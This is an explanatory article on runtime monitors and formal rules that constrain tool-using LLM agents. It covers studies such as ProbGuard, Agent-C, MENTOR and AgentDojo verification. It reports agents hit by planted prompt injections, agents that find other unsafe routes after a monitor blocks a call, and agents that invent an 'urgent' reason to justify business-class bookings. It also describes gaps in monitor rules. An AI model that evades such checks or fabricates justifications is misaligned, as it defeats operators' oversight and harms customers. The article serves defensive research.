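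The estimate therefore describes what this agent usually does, and it may be wrong after a change of model, instructions or tools. *ProbGuard* reports that the method can improve safety in household and driving tasks while preserving task performance. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites a household-agent study in which runtime monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65 per cent. This may be a useful improvement, but about a third of the unsafe actions remained, so monitoring is no substitute for a rule such as "no refund before verification" where one can be written.

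### What the agent does after a blocked call

An agent usually responds to a blocked call by trying something else. Ray ran a small agent through 949 sessions in which outsiders had planted harmful instructions in its data. Without a monitor, the agent carried out the planted task in 4.7 per cent of sessions. A strict monitor reduced this to 0.4 per cent but blocked 78 per cent of calls. The agent also completed the user's task less often, in 18.0 per cent of sessions, down from 25.4 per cent. In a separate comparison of 389 sessions run with and without the monitor, 34 ended in harm only without it and five only with it.

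Ray also proves that records of unmonitored sessions are not enough to determine how well a monitor will work. Two agents that behave identically without a monitor can respond differently when a monitor blocks a call. One may stop, while the other proposes a new violation.

Dantas and colleagues report a more discouraging result, also from τ-bench. A monitor blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The survey calls this loss the verifier tax and notes that the evidence for it comes from a single study.

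Tests of Agent-C suggest that the effect on task completion depends on the monitor. On the retail tasks, an agent based on the open model Qwen3-32B completed 25.5 per cent of tasks within the rules without a monitor. It completed 9.6 per cent with DynaGuard, in which a second language model judges each call, and 53.3 per cent with Agent-C. Agent-C has the model generate another call and reports persistent failures to it, which may account for part of the difference.

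In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) argue that agents need advice as well as prohibitions, since an agent that doesn't know what it should do first may keep proposing the same blocked call. Like the drone's shield, theirs solves a game between agent and environment, but it also recommends calls that fulfil outstanding duties, as well as blocking unsafe ones. For instance, if the agent must book a trip, the shield doesn't let it end the session until a booking has succeeded, though it can't produce a booking if every flight is full.

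### From a written policy to a formal rule

A monitor enforces the formal rule, which may differ from the policy that people wrote. τ-bench's retail policy allows a refund only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Kamath and colleagues translate this into a condition that the payment method is the original one or has an identifier containing the text "gift_card". As printed, the condition doesn't check that the card exists or belongs to the customer. Another rule or the refund tool may check this, but the proof about the printed condition doesn't establish it.

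The policy also requires the customer's explicit consent before the agent cancels an order. Kamath and colleagues added a tool for recording the customer's consent, and their rule allows a cancellation only after the agent has used it. The monitor therefore guarantees that the agent recorded consent, but that record could be wrong. A button that the customer has to press would be better evidence of consent.

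Language models can write formal rules, but their mistakes are hard to notice. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the retail policy, and an agent scored exactly the same with the translated rules as with the handwritten ones. But before the agent opens a customer's profile, the handwritten rule requires an identity check that returned the same customer, while the generated rule, as printed, requires only that some identity check succeeded. This difference matters only when the agent tries to open a profile other than the verified customer's.

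On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of language models' translations into a language for planning problems had the right meaning. The rate may differ for translations of company policies. The survey gives seven of its nine main claims the lowest certainty grade, because each rests on one or two studies in narrow fields.

MENTOR tries to catch such errors with a second language model, which reads the manual independently and writes sample sessions labeled pass or fail. A program compares these labels with the formal rules' results, and the models revise whichever seems wrong. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't prove the rules capture every requirement. Both models might misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way.

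A monitor can enforce a correct rule only if it gets the relevant facts in a form it can use. In MENTOR's travel example, the agent may book business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is available. Unshielded agents often invented an urgent reason. The shield checks the condition strictly, but it relies on another language model to interpret the task and some tool outputs, and that model can make mistakes.

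In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) applied five rules of the form "no risky action without earlier approval" to recorded sessions from the AgentDojo benchmark. The records contained no approvals, so the rules flagged every action of a risky type. They flagged 70.1 per cent of 1,931 successful attacks, but also 29.3 per cent of 123 harmless sessions, including 79.2 per cent of the harmless sessions in banking tasks.

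An earlier version of the same monitor treated the letters "ack" in a tool's name as a sign of approval, so it classified tools for the messaging service Slack as approvals. It also misclassified some read-only tools. Correcting both errors raised the share of attacks it flagged from 61.6 to 70.1 per cent, without any change to the logical rules.
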